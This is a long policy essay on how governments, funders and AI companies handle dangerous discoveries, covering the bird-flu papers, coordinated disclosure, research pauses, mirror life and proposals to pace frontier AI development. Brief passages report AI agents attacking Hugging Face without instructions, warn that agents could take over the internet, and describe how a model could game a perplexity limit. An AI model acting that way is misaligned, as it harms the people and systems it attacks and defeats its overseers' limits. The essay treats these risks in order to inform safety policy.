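Biology provides the best-known test of official review. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people who catch it but rarely spreads from person to person. The altered viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. The American government funded both teams, which submitted their results to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

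In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals delayed publication. Officials could not find a practical way to send the full papers to scientists and health agencies that needed them. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured eventual publication in full.

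When the board met again in March 2012, it saw revised papers and heard new information, including evidence that the viruses were less dangerous to ferrets than many people had assumed. This time it supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within about three months.

Supporters of official review can point out that the board changed its mind after seeing better evidence, as a reviewer should. Critics can answer that the board had little choice once restricted distribution proved impractical, because the only options left were to publish everything or to withhold the details from people working on defences. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the papers, but that is weak evidence that publication was safe, because a rare disaster would probably not have happened yet even if publication was unsafe.

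The timing was the clearest failure. The board reviewed the work only after the teams had made the viruses, written the papers and sent them to editors and reviewers. Fouchier had already described his results at a scientific conference. Even if the board had kept to its first recommendation, many people would have known the result was possible, and some would have known how to achieve it. An AI company's finding needs review earlier, preferably before the company's staff have circulated it.

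The 12–6 vote is also a reason to doubt a government's claim that expert review settles a question. A third of the board's voting members disagreed with the others after reading the same papers and hearing the same briefings. If six of these experts could each have released a paper on their own, the unilateralist's curse would have applied to them too.

### A proposal for reporting to government

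*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a system that would bring the government in earlier. The system adapts coordinated disclosure from computer security to the dual-use capabilities of AI models and has three groups of participants.

*Finders* discover what a model can do. They include the developer, outside evaluators under contract, independent researchers and government testers. A *coordinator* receives their reports, judges how serious they are and passes on the important ones. It would preferably be a government office that Congress creates for the purpose. *Defenders* can reduce the danger. They might be federal agencies, AI companies, or businesses such as DNA suppliers that can refuse dangerous orders.

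In one of the paper's examples of how the process is supposed to work, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help. It tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA tests the claim itself, is alarmed, and informs the president's National Security Council. The company tightens its security, then works with several agencies to find and repair flaws in power grids and other systems. A year later an adversary has a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

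The example is encouraging partly because it assumes that the defenders get a year, the flaws have patches, and a capability report doesn't need to contain a weapon. A thief could learn something useful from a report that a model is good at finding flaws, but a report containing the flaw itself may be all an attacker needs. An office that collected such findings from every leading company would be an extremely attractive target for spies. O'Brien and colleagues recognize this problem and want the coordinator to take in only the information it needs to sort reports, and to protect that information with very strong security.

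Companies also have reasons not to report at all. They fear the government will leak their trade secrets. A person whose model works out nuclear secrets might have broken the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act by receiving them, although the use of AI raises new legal questions. Confirming a finding may itself be a crime, for instance if the only sure way to test a recipe for an illegal drug is to make it. The proposal would therefore protect companies that report, shield whistleblowers from retaliation, and set deadlines, as existing rules for serious cyber incidents do. Without a trusted place to take a discovery, a frustrated researcher may publish it.

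The cost is modest. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an office with 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually, most of them from five to ten companies. But their estimate covers only reports about what models can do. If models begin to produce dangerous findings in large numbers, each report may need weeks of a specialist's time, and the estimate would be much too low.

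CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has suggested a related system for dangers that nobody has listed. Developers would register their most advanced models before or during training, and would have to report any previously unseen harmful capabilities. CSET admits that nobody yet knows how to search for these systematically.

### What exists in late 2026

The proposal dates from when an executive order by President Biden required companies to report some test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The federal arrangements that replaced it are mostly voluntary and spread across several bodies.

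The natural place for a coordinator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department that tests new models. O'Brien and colleagues considered its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, as one of four offices for the role, partly because companies might speak more freely to a body that does not regulate them. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

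The centre is poorly prepared to take on more work. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

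Other arrangements cover parts of the problem. In response to an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House had completed a framework by early August for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, stresses that the government invites companies to take part but cannot compel them. Since 16 October, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, federal guidance has also asked developers to voluntarily report incidents and near misses in which AI agents act without instructions to CAISSI and an NSA centre. These reports would not cover a weakness in encryption that a model found because a researcher asked it to look, since the model was following instructions.

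Leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September, in which they agreed to work with independent auditors on whether their systems behave as intended. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking systems in unintended ways. These promises do not cover dangerous findings either. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported, but it has no legal force.

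The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, could do more. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Under its charter, which the *Wall Street Journal* described, it must review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements under existing law. The force could use that review to create a coordinator, though reporting to it would probably be voluntary, since only Congress could impose a broad new duty to report.

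| | O'Brien and colleagues' proposal | Federal arrangements in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Required by Congress, with deadlines | Voluntary |
| Who receives reports | One coordinator | CAISSI and an NSA centre for incidents; for findings, whichever agency the company approaches |
| Who responds | A lead agency for each kind of risk | Agencies decide case by case |
| Money | About $8 million a year to handle reports | $10 million a year for all of CAISSI's work |

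The encryption findings show that an improvised response can work once. But OpenAI and Anthropic already had close contacts in Washington, and it was fairly clear which agencies understood encryption. A start-up whose model proposed a dangerous new material might not know whom to call.

### Governments that want the hazard

The obvious worry about giving dangerous findings to governments is that governments will use them. Mint notes that the United States has long hoarded software flaws that others haven't discovered, including flaws in American software used abroad, to exploit when they will have the most effect. By giving defenders early access to Mythos, Anthropic threatened to make some of America's own cyberweapons ineffective.

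Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026, though he offers no evidence that it did. If the agency kept them secret to use them, the world lost a chance to replace the weak encryption with less haste. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in any decision to keep a weakness secret.

Supporters reply that a finding from a commercial AI model makes a poor secret weapon, because the company also has it, a rival may have it soon, and the government's own networks may depend on the system it breaks. An agency that expects others to make the same discovery has a good reason to get the weakness fixed. The agencies' public advice in December to replace the old encryption quickly is consistent with this reasoning, but also with a government that protects its own networks first and exploits everyone else's in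 the meantime.

The reply is weaker when a finding gives an advantage to whoever attacks first, because a government would have good reason to keep and use it. The most useful protection would be a rule, written in advance, that sends such a finding to a board with civilian members and makes secrecy expire unless the board votes to renew it. Putting the intelligence chief in charge of AI policy undermines this protection, because he leads the agencies with the most to gain from keeping dangerous findings.

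### Findings that embarrass the government

Officials may also withhold a finding because it is inconvenient. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes a *WIRED* report about a completed government study of weaknesses in AI systems, based on an October 2024 testing exercise. Several people familiar with the study said the government withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former staff member said releasing such work had been very difficult under Biden as well. These accounts are anonymous, and the agency declined to comment, but they suggest the problem does not depend on which party is in power.

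The move to bring CAISSI closer to the White House raises the same concern. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but a coordinator needs a reputation for impartiality more than prominence, because companies and whistleblowers can refuse to use a voluntary system they don't trust.

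Companies suppress embarrassing findings too, so leaving decisions with them does not remove the problem. Government control changes the penalty for speaking. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know about the encryption weaknesses are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak publicly. Others have resorted to guessing. One respected engineer tried to work out the hidden weakness from the list of methods that the NSA told operators to remove, so even careful official advice gave readers something to analyse.

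A government could keep the technical details secret without hiding everything else. It could announce that it has received a serious finding, name the independent reviewers, and give a date for the next decision. Members of Congress with clearances could see the rest. This would not have satisfied *The Progressive*'s staff, who thought the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, but it would make it much harder for a government to stay silent for political convenience.

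### Countries outside the arrangement

A national system can bind only one country. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if every laboratory defers to its own country's law, the unilateralist's curse reappears among countries, and the most permissive government decides for the world. If five governments each have a 10% chance of wrongly allowing release, the chance that at least one does so is again 41%. O'Brien and colleagues name China and the United Kingdom as the next priorities for reporting systems, but their proposal does not cover those systems.

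The bird flu papers already involved more than one authority. An American board advised on work done in Rotterdam, and the Dutch government then required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he could publish. The American board had influence because the research had American funding and the editors of a journal based in Washington wanted to publish it. The board would have had much less influence over a privately funded laboratory publishing on its own website.

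Supporters can fairly answer that a few governments are easier to bring to an agreement than dozens of laboratories. If two governments controlled every laboratory that could make a certain finding, the risk in the example would fall to 19%, even without any agreement between them. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so American rules would cover a large share of the problem for now. But people everywhere are at risk. Banks and hospitals in other countries use the same encryption as American ones, and under a purely American system their governments would learn of a weakness only when Washington chose to tell them. A government that expected to hear late would have good reason to search for such weaknesses itself.

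## The case for slowing, stopping or reordering research

Government control begins once somebody has made a dangerous discovery, and by then a laboratory abroad may be close to the same result. Other policies apply earlier, to the research itself. Scientists or governments can stop one line of research that looks too dangerous. They can slow the whole search, which gives institutions longer to deal with the results. They can also change the order of discoveries, so that a defence comes before the hazard it guards against.

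Stopping research requires the most knowledge, because someone has to identify what to stop. Slowing research doesn't require identifying a specific hazard, but it achieves little unless rivals slow down too. A single funder can begin reordering research, provided it can tell defensive research from offensive research.

### Asilomar and the pauses on virus research

In July 1974, a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, a new method of joining genes from different species. Berg had already put off a plan to insert DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria, because colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and cause cancer. The committee specified which experiments to postpone, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

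About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed to let most experiments resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as evidence grew that the work was safer than scientists had feared.

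Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can stop voluntarily, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories had mastered the method, most depended on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell. The participants also left biological weapons off the agenda, so they did not have to plan for anyone who wanted to cause harm.

A government can stop research it pays for by withholding the money. In October 2014, three years after the dispute over the bird flu papers began, the United States paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air. Scientists call such work *gain-of-function* research. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials replaced it with expert review before funding.

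Officials had trouble deciding what the pause should cover. At first it included projects to adapt the MERS virus to mice. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers wanted an adapted virus for testing treatments. The work would have made the virus more dangerous to mice, but it would also have helped to develop drugs for people, and officials soon exempted some of these projects.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a broader pause on federally funded work that could have serious consequences for society by making a pathogen more harmful or contagious. The order also ended American funding for such work in countries including China and Iran. It gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy, but the deadline passed without one. In the meantime, some researchers might have dropped harmless work out of caution, and others might have decided that the order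 did not apply to them.

A funding pause also doesn't bind people who don't need the funding. Trump's order asked officials for a plan to oversee privately funded research, which the earlier pause had not covered. The leading AI companies pay for their own work, so a government would need a law or the companies' consent to stop it.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, argued in *Science* against making one.

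They reached this judgment from theory:

1. Immune systems recognize and destroy microbes with molecules that have to fit the microbe's own. Many of these would not fit a mirror bacterium.
2. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have the same difficulty.
3. Some nutrients have no handedness, so a mirror bacterium could probably find food.
4. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

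The third step is the least certain, because a microbe that can digest only some of the available food might grow too slowly to spread. But the only conclusive test would be to build the organism, which could cause the disaster if the scientists are right. Researchers can check parts of the argument more safely by exposing immune cells to single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

The scientists estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so they were asking people to give up a distant goal rather than a working technology. They did not ask for a halt to useful related work, such as research on mirror proteins, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The hard cases are structures more complex than a single molecule but simpler than a cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make those drugs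 easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium.

No treaty specifically bans making a mirror cell. In 2026, restraint still depends mainly on scientists and funders choosing not to attempt or fund the work.

### Restricting data about pathogens

A government can also restrict access to what dangerous research needs, such as data. In February 2026, as Newsmax reported, more than 100 researchers endorsed a proposal in *Science* to limit access to a narrow class of data about pathogens. Some AI models learn from genetic sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and one trained on sensitive virus data might help someone design a dangerous virus. Some developers leave such data out of training, but if the data is free to download, anyone can retrain an open model on it.

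The researchers want governments to let only approved scientists study the riskiest new biological data, as with medical records, and to keep most other biological data open. Medicine has worked under similar privacy rules for years, so the burden on research should be bearable, but the researchers warn governments not to shut out scientists in poorer institutions and countries.

The difficulty is again deciding what to restrict. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, says that no expert-backed framework identifies which datasets pose a serious risk. The proposal also covers only new data, so it would not restrict the copies of older data that people already have.

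### When bans hold

Mirror life is a better candidate for a ban than most hazards. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* surveys past attempts to control technology and concludes that bans can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority decides. In 1995, countries agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in battle. Bans on human cloning have apparently succeeded because hardly anyone wants it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and privately, or have strong reasons to want it. None of the bans Sandberg studied was completely effective.

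Breaking encryption with mathematics fits the second description almost exactly. One person with a capable model can look for an attack, spies and criminals would value it, and no authority could forbid the search everywhere. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, but that request could have stopped only one line of research at those two companies. A ban also cannot cover hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

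The most capable AI models are a more promising target for restrictions. Enormous demand for them makes a ban harder. But training one takes a huge data centre, and only a few companies can afford it, so a government can identify who is doing it. Most proposals to slow the search therefore apply to the models rather than the findings.

### Four ways to slow down

Lukas Finnveden made the broadest proposal, suggesting in Forethought's *Project Ideas* that the world might limit its overall rate of innovation. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that AI developers pause together when one finds a dangerous capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for the industry to improve its models more slowly. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits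 that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor their models better.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who would verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's cap | Innovation or economic growth reaches about five times its 2023 rate | Unsolved; perhaps governments monitoring one another |
| Coordinated pausing | One developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | The developers, a shared auditor or the state, depending on the version |
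| Amodei's waiting period | A company finishes training a much more capable model | Outside evaluators inside each company |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A model passes a threshold without matching gains in safety | Government or licensed testers |
| Pachocki's common limits | A model reaches an agreed score for predicting text, or another agreed limit | Not specified |

Under Finnveden's cap, a century's worth of progress at the 2023 rate would take at least 20 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might achieve that much in a decade. The cap would give governments more time to respond, but they would struggle to measure the progress they were limiting. Economic output is a poor measure, because a method for breaking encryption could ruin a country without adding anything to its output. Finnveden calls verification a big open problem. He suggests that engineers might design chips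 that cannot train AI, or that countries such as the United States and China might monitor each other closely enough to rule out secret AI research.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme asks for much less, and they set out how it would work:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
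4. They study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes when it meets an agreed standard of safety.

Pausing could be voluntary, with public pressure as the only sanction. Developers could instead sign an agreement, hire the same auditor, or face a legal duty to stop. All these versions address the complaint that a careful company gains little by pausing while its rivals continue. But a company that reports a failed test stops the whole industry, including itself, so it has a strong reason not to test thoroughly. Every rival also learns from the report that the capability is within reach. And because a failed test triggers the pause, the scheme would miss a hazard that nobody had thought to test for.

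Companies that agree to hold back their products may also break the law. American antitrust rules forbid competitors from agreeing to restrict output to protect their profits, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation, even if the companies would win. Congress or the regulators could say which safety agreements are acceptable. A legal duty to pause would avoid much of the problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

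### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI now does much of the work of building better AI, and he fears this will outpace people's ability to control it. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He does not want companies to stop training models, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make models safer.

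On 30 November, Amodei (2026) added detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the two that deal directly with speed. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During the wait, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. The other would bar companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety improved equivalently. An agency such as CAISSI would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values for them.

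Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that the wait could grow over time. The company has also delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

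Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, complains that a 14-day wait is very short. He supposes that AI will pass through six more generations once it starts improving itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time that Amodei says he wants. These totals are upper limits, because a company could keep using its older models to develop the next one while it waited.

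The waiting period would also do little to prevent dangerous findings. It restricts using a new model to improve AI, but researchers could still use the model on its first day to look for weaknesses in encryption or to design proteins. The waiting period would delay the next, more powerful model and anything researchers might discover with it.

Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to check that companies keep such promises. Six researchers from METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, have had access similar to Anthropic employees' since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators cannot confirm that a company has waited unless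 they can see which model is doing which research.

Some politicians think a slowdown is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The bill would go further than any of these proposals, but it again raises the problem of specifying what to restrict. Officials would have to predict whether a model will be uncontrollable before a company trains it, or find out by testing a model that already exists.

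### Pachocki's limit on prediction

Pachocki wants a limit that does not require a list of dangerous capabilities. A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in text. If it assigns the correct token a probability *p*, its error on that token is −log *p*. Its *log-perplexity* is its average error over text outside its training data, and a lower value means better predictions.

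OpenAI published scores measured on its own internal code. The third column below converts them into probabilities, assuming, as is usual, that the logarithm is natural.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
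| Expected | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The improvement in prediction looks small next to the change in what the models could do. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and it began getting important results when it used the model that scored 0.76. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more surprises at about 0.7 and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

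This is the only one of the AI proposals designed with unknown abilities in mind, so it is especially relevant to hazards that nobody has listed. But the measure has serious faults. Pachocki himself points out that it misses progress made after the main stage of training. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

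Scores from different companies are not comparable either. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a 25% chance. One treats the word as a single token, so its error is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, so its average error per token is 0.69. The predictions are equally good, but the second model's score is half as large. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit. Measuring the error per character would correct for this, but the companies would also need a common test text that none of them had used in training.

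A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. They still think the proposal would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down, and that it could be part of a better system. Pachocki has not yet said what the first limit should be or who would check it. Embedded evaluators are the natural choice to check it, since they could watch the scores during training and might notice cheating.

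### Rivals who do not slow down

All of these proposals depend on competitors' cooperation. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's first essay. Governments did not support it. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Punto Informatico suggests that the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more willing to pass a law, but Trump could veto it.

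Amodei also wants to slow China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against the theft of models. If these measures work, American companies can take more time, but only as much as their lead allows. The measures also make it harder to persuade China to join the global agreement that Amodei wants, because a Chinese official could reasonably ask why his country should accept a limit on the pace of AI development from the people who are restricting its supply of chips.

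thezvi thinks that the American lead is large enough to make this worry manageable. He would also like Amodei, who calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", to say whether he would want one if every country took part. The answer matters, because better monitoring could make a pause feasible but could not make it desirable to someone who thinks the lost benefits are too great. Economists' formal models of delay try to weigh those benefits against the danger.

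### Putting defences first

Reordering research depends much less on what rivals do. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out the principle of *differential technology development*, which says that governments and funders should try to bring forward technologies that reduce the risks of others, and delay the dangerous ones. Sandberg, who builds on their paper, thinks bringing protection forward deserves more attention because bans are so often evaded.

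One technology can make another less dangerous in several ways. A *safety technology* changes the risky one, as carbon capture does when it reduces a power station's emissions. A *defensive technology* protects people from the harm, as a vaccine does. A *substitute* does the same job with less risk, so people have less reason to use the dangerous version.

The case for reordering research holds even if all bans eventually fail. Sandberg considers Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide. If so, nobody can keep a dangerous technology away for ever, but people may still be able to decide what they have ready when it arrives.

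In post-quantum cryptography, the defence came first. Cryptographers had known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break RSA, and they had standard replacements ready before anyone had built one. But many organizations had still not installed the new methods in 2026, when AI models found weaknesses in some of the old ones. A defence protects people only once it is in use, so what matters is the order in which technologies are deployed.

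Long sea voyages are an example of technologies arriving in the wrong order. European ships carried diseases such as smallpox to the Americas centuries before anyone had a vaccine, and the epidemics killed a large part of the population. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after ocean travel, and says that the opposite order would have prevented those disasters. That is probably too hopeful, since somebody would also have had to vaccinate the people of the Americas, but without a vaccine nobody could have protected them.

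A single government, charity or company can pay for a defence without anyone else's agreement. Amodei's waiting period also partly reorders research, because it lets a company use a new model for safety work before using it to build a stronger one. The same rule could apply to findings. For example, a developer might spend the first weeks with a new model looking for flaws in hospital software and helping to fix them before letting customers use the model's full abilities.

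Defensive research is often hard to separate from offensive research. Scientists who made bird flu more contagious said the results would help the world prepare for a pandemic. A program that finds flaws in hospital software would be equally useful to an extortionist, and cryptographers have to try to break a new encryption method to test it. A funder who supports all research with a defensive purpose will therefore also fund the discovery of some new attacks.

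General defences, such as filtered air or a combination of two unrelated encryption methods, avoid this problem because people can build them without studying a particular attack. They are the best use of this policy against hazards that nobody can identify yet.

Defences do not exist for every dangerous technology. Finnveden, in his essay for Forethought, can easily imagine physical defences against a deadly pandemic, but he knows of no technology that would offer a cheap and convenient defence against a nuclear bomb exploding nearby. If AI uncovered an easy way to make such a bomb, there would be no defence to develop sooner, and governments would have to keep people from getting the materials or the instructions.

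## How to look for hazards nobody has named

All four policies depend on a researcher recognizing that a result is dangerous before anyone can fix the flaw, restrict access, tell a government or stop the work. OpenAI and Anthropic say they test their models on cryptography partly to learn what the models can do before release, and partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They knew to look there because people have worried about broken encryption for decades, but it is harder to look for a danger that nobody has described.

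### Working back from a harm

In *threat modelling*, an analyst starts with a harm and works backwards through the ways somebody could cause it. Suppose the harm is theft from thousands of bank accounts at once. A thief could trick customers into giving up their passwords, bribe the bank's staff, or break the encryption that protects the bank's connections. Breaking the encryption would take a stolen key, a flaw in the software, or a solution to the underlying mathematical problem. Solving that problem would take a large quantum computer or a new mathematical method. The analyst then asks which of these steps AI could make easier, and testers try those steps.

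Threat modelling starts from a harm and works back to possible causes, so it can point to a hazard before anyone knows the details. An analyst can list "a new mathematical method" as a cause without knowing what the method might be. There are far fewer kinds of catastrophe than ways to cause one, so a short list of harms can lead to many unfamiliar causes if the analyst leaves room for them. But threat modelling misses any harm that nobody thinks to start from, and it does not show which unknown cause is likely to appear first.

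A list of threats also affects where developers put their effort. When Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, nearly all did well on long-recognized problems such as hate speech and privacy. They did much worse in newer areas such as scientific research, where ordinary questions sometimes drew out restricted expert knowledge. Tong and colleagues think the likely reason is that developers have trained models mostly against the risks that people defined first.

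Structured forecasting can help estimate which hazards will come first. In one version, the Delphi method, experts separately estimate how likely an event is and write down their reasons. An organizer shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and sharing the reasons gives everyone knowledge that only one expert had.

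The experts who spoke publicly about AI and encryption in 2026 had no such process. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă* summarizes an article in *The Times* in which the Fields medalist Peter Scholze warned that all public-key cryptography was in danger. He estimated that breaking it is mathematically no harder than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that an Anthropic system had reportedly just solved. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London suspected that AI companies were hiding results on encryption or selling them to the government, because they had published so much mathematics and nothing on that subject.

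On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to doubt Buzzard's guess that the companies were withholding breakthroughs. A week later, two of them confirmed that they had withheld findings. Buzzard was right, but one case cannot show whose reasoning was better. Both men were also guessing about discoveries the companies had already made, and a good forecast a year earlier would have helped defenders much more.

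### Open-ended testing by experts

Testers can also start by seeing what the model can do, without choosing a harm first. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company gives its models unsolved research problems while it is still developing them. In May 2026, one of these models overturned a long-standing belief about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart, a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes it as a general-purpose model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem. A company therefore cannot limit its search for hazards to specialized scientific systems.

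Anthropic ran a more concentrated search in July 2026. Willison (2026) reports that it spent $100,000 on having its Mythos Preview model look for weaknesses in cryptography. The prompts asked for "proper research to find genuinely hard findings". Nobody told the model which weakness to find, but people had chosen the field. The same money spread over a hundred fields would have paid for only a shallow look at each.

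A shallow search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a certain weakness each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. Ten attempts would all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and the chance of missing it would fall below 5% only after 59 attempts. OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten results, but Willison noticed that it did not say how many other problems it spent as much on without success. Outsiders need that number to judge how much evidence a failed search provides.

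Open-ended testing also needs somebody who can recognize a dangerous result, and a cryptographer may see nothing alarming in a new protein. When the search succeeds, the company has a dangerous secret to protect. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. This would leave OpenAI with fewer such secrets, but it would also leave more of the search to others. Researchers can follow the instruction only if they can tell beforehand which problems these are.

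### Automated capability discovery

Human testers are expensive, and they tend to try things that would occur to other people like them. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one AI model test another. The *scientist* model invents tasks and the *subject* model attempts them, and the same model can play both parts. The process is a loop:

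1. Keep an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. Show the scientist a random sample from the archive and ask it to propose an interesting new family of tasks. The scientist writes the instructions and the scoring method as a computer program.
3. Have the scientist check its program for errors, see how easily the subject solves the tasks, and adjust the difficulty.
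4. Compare the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and discard it if it adds nothing interesting.
5. Have the subject attempt the tasks several times. The program scores tasks that have one right answer, and an AI judge scores the rest.
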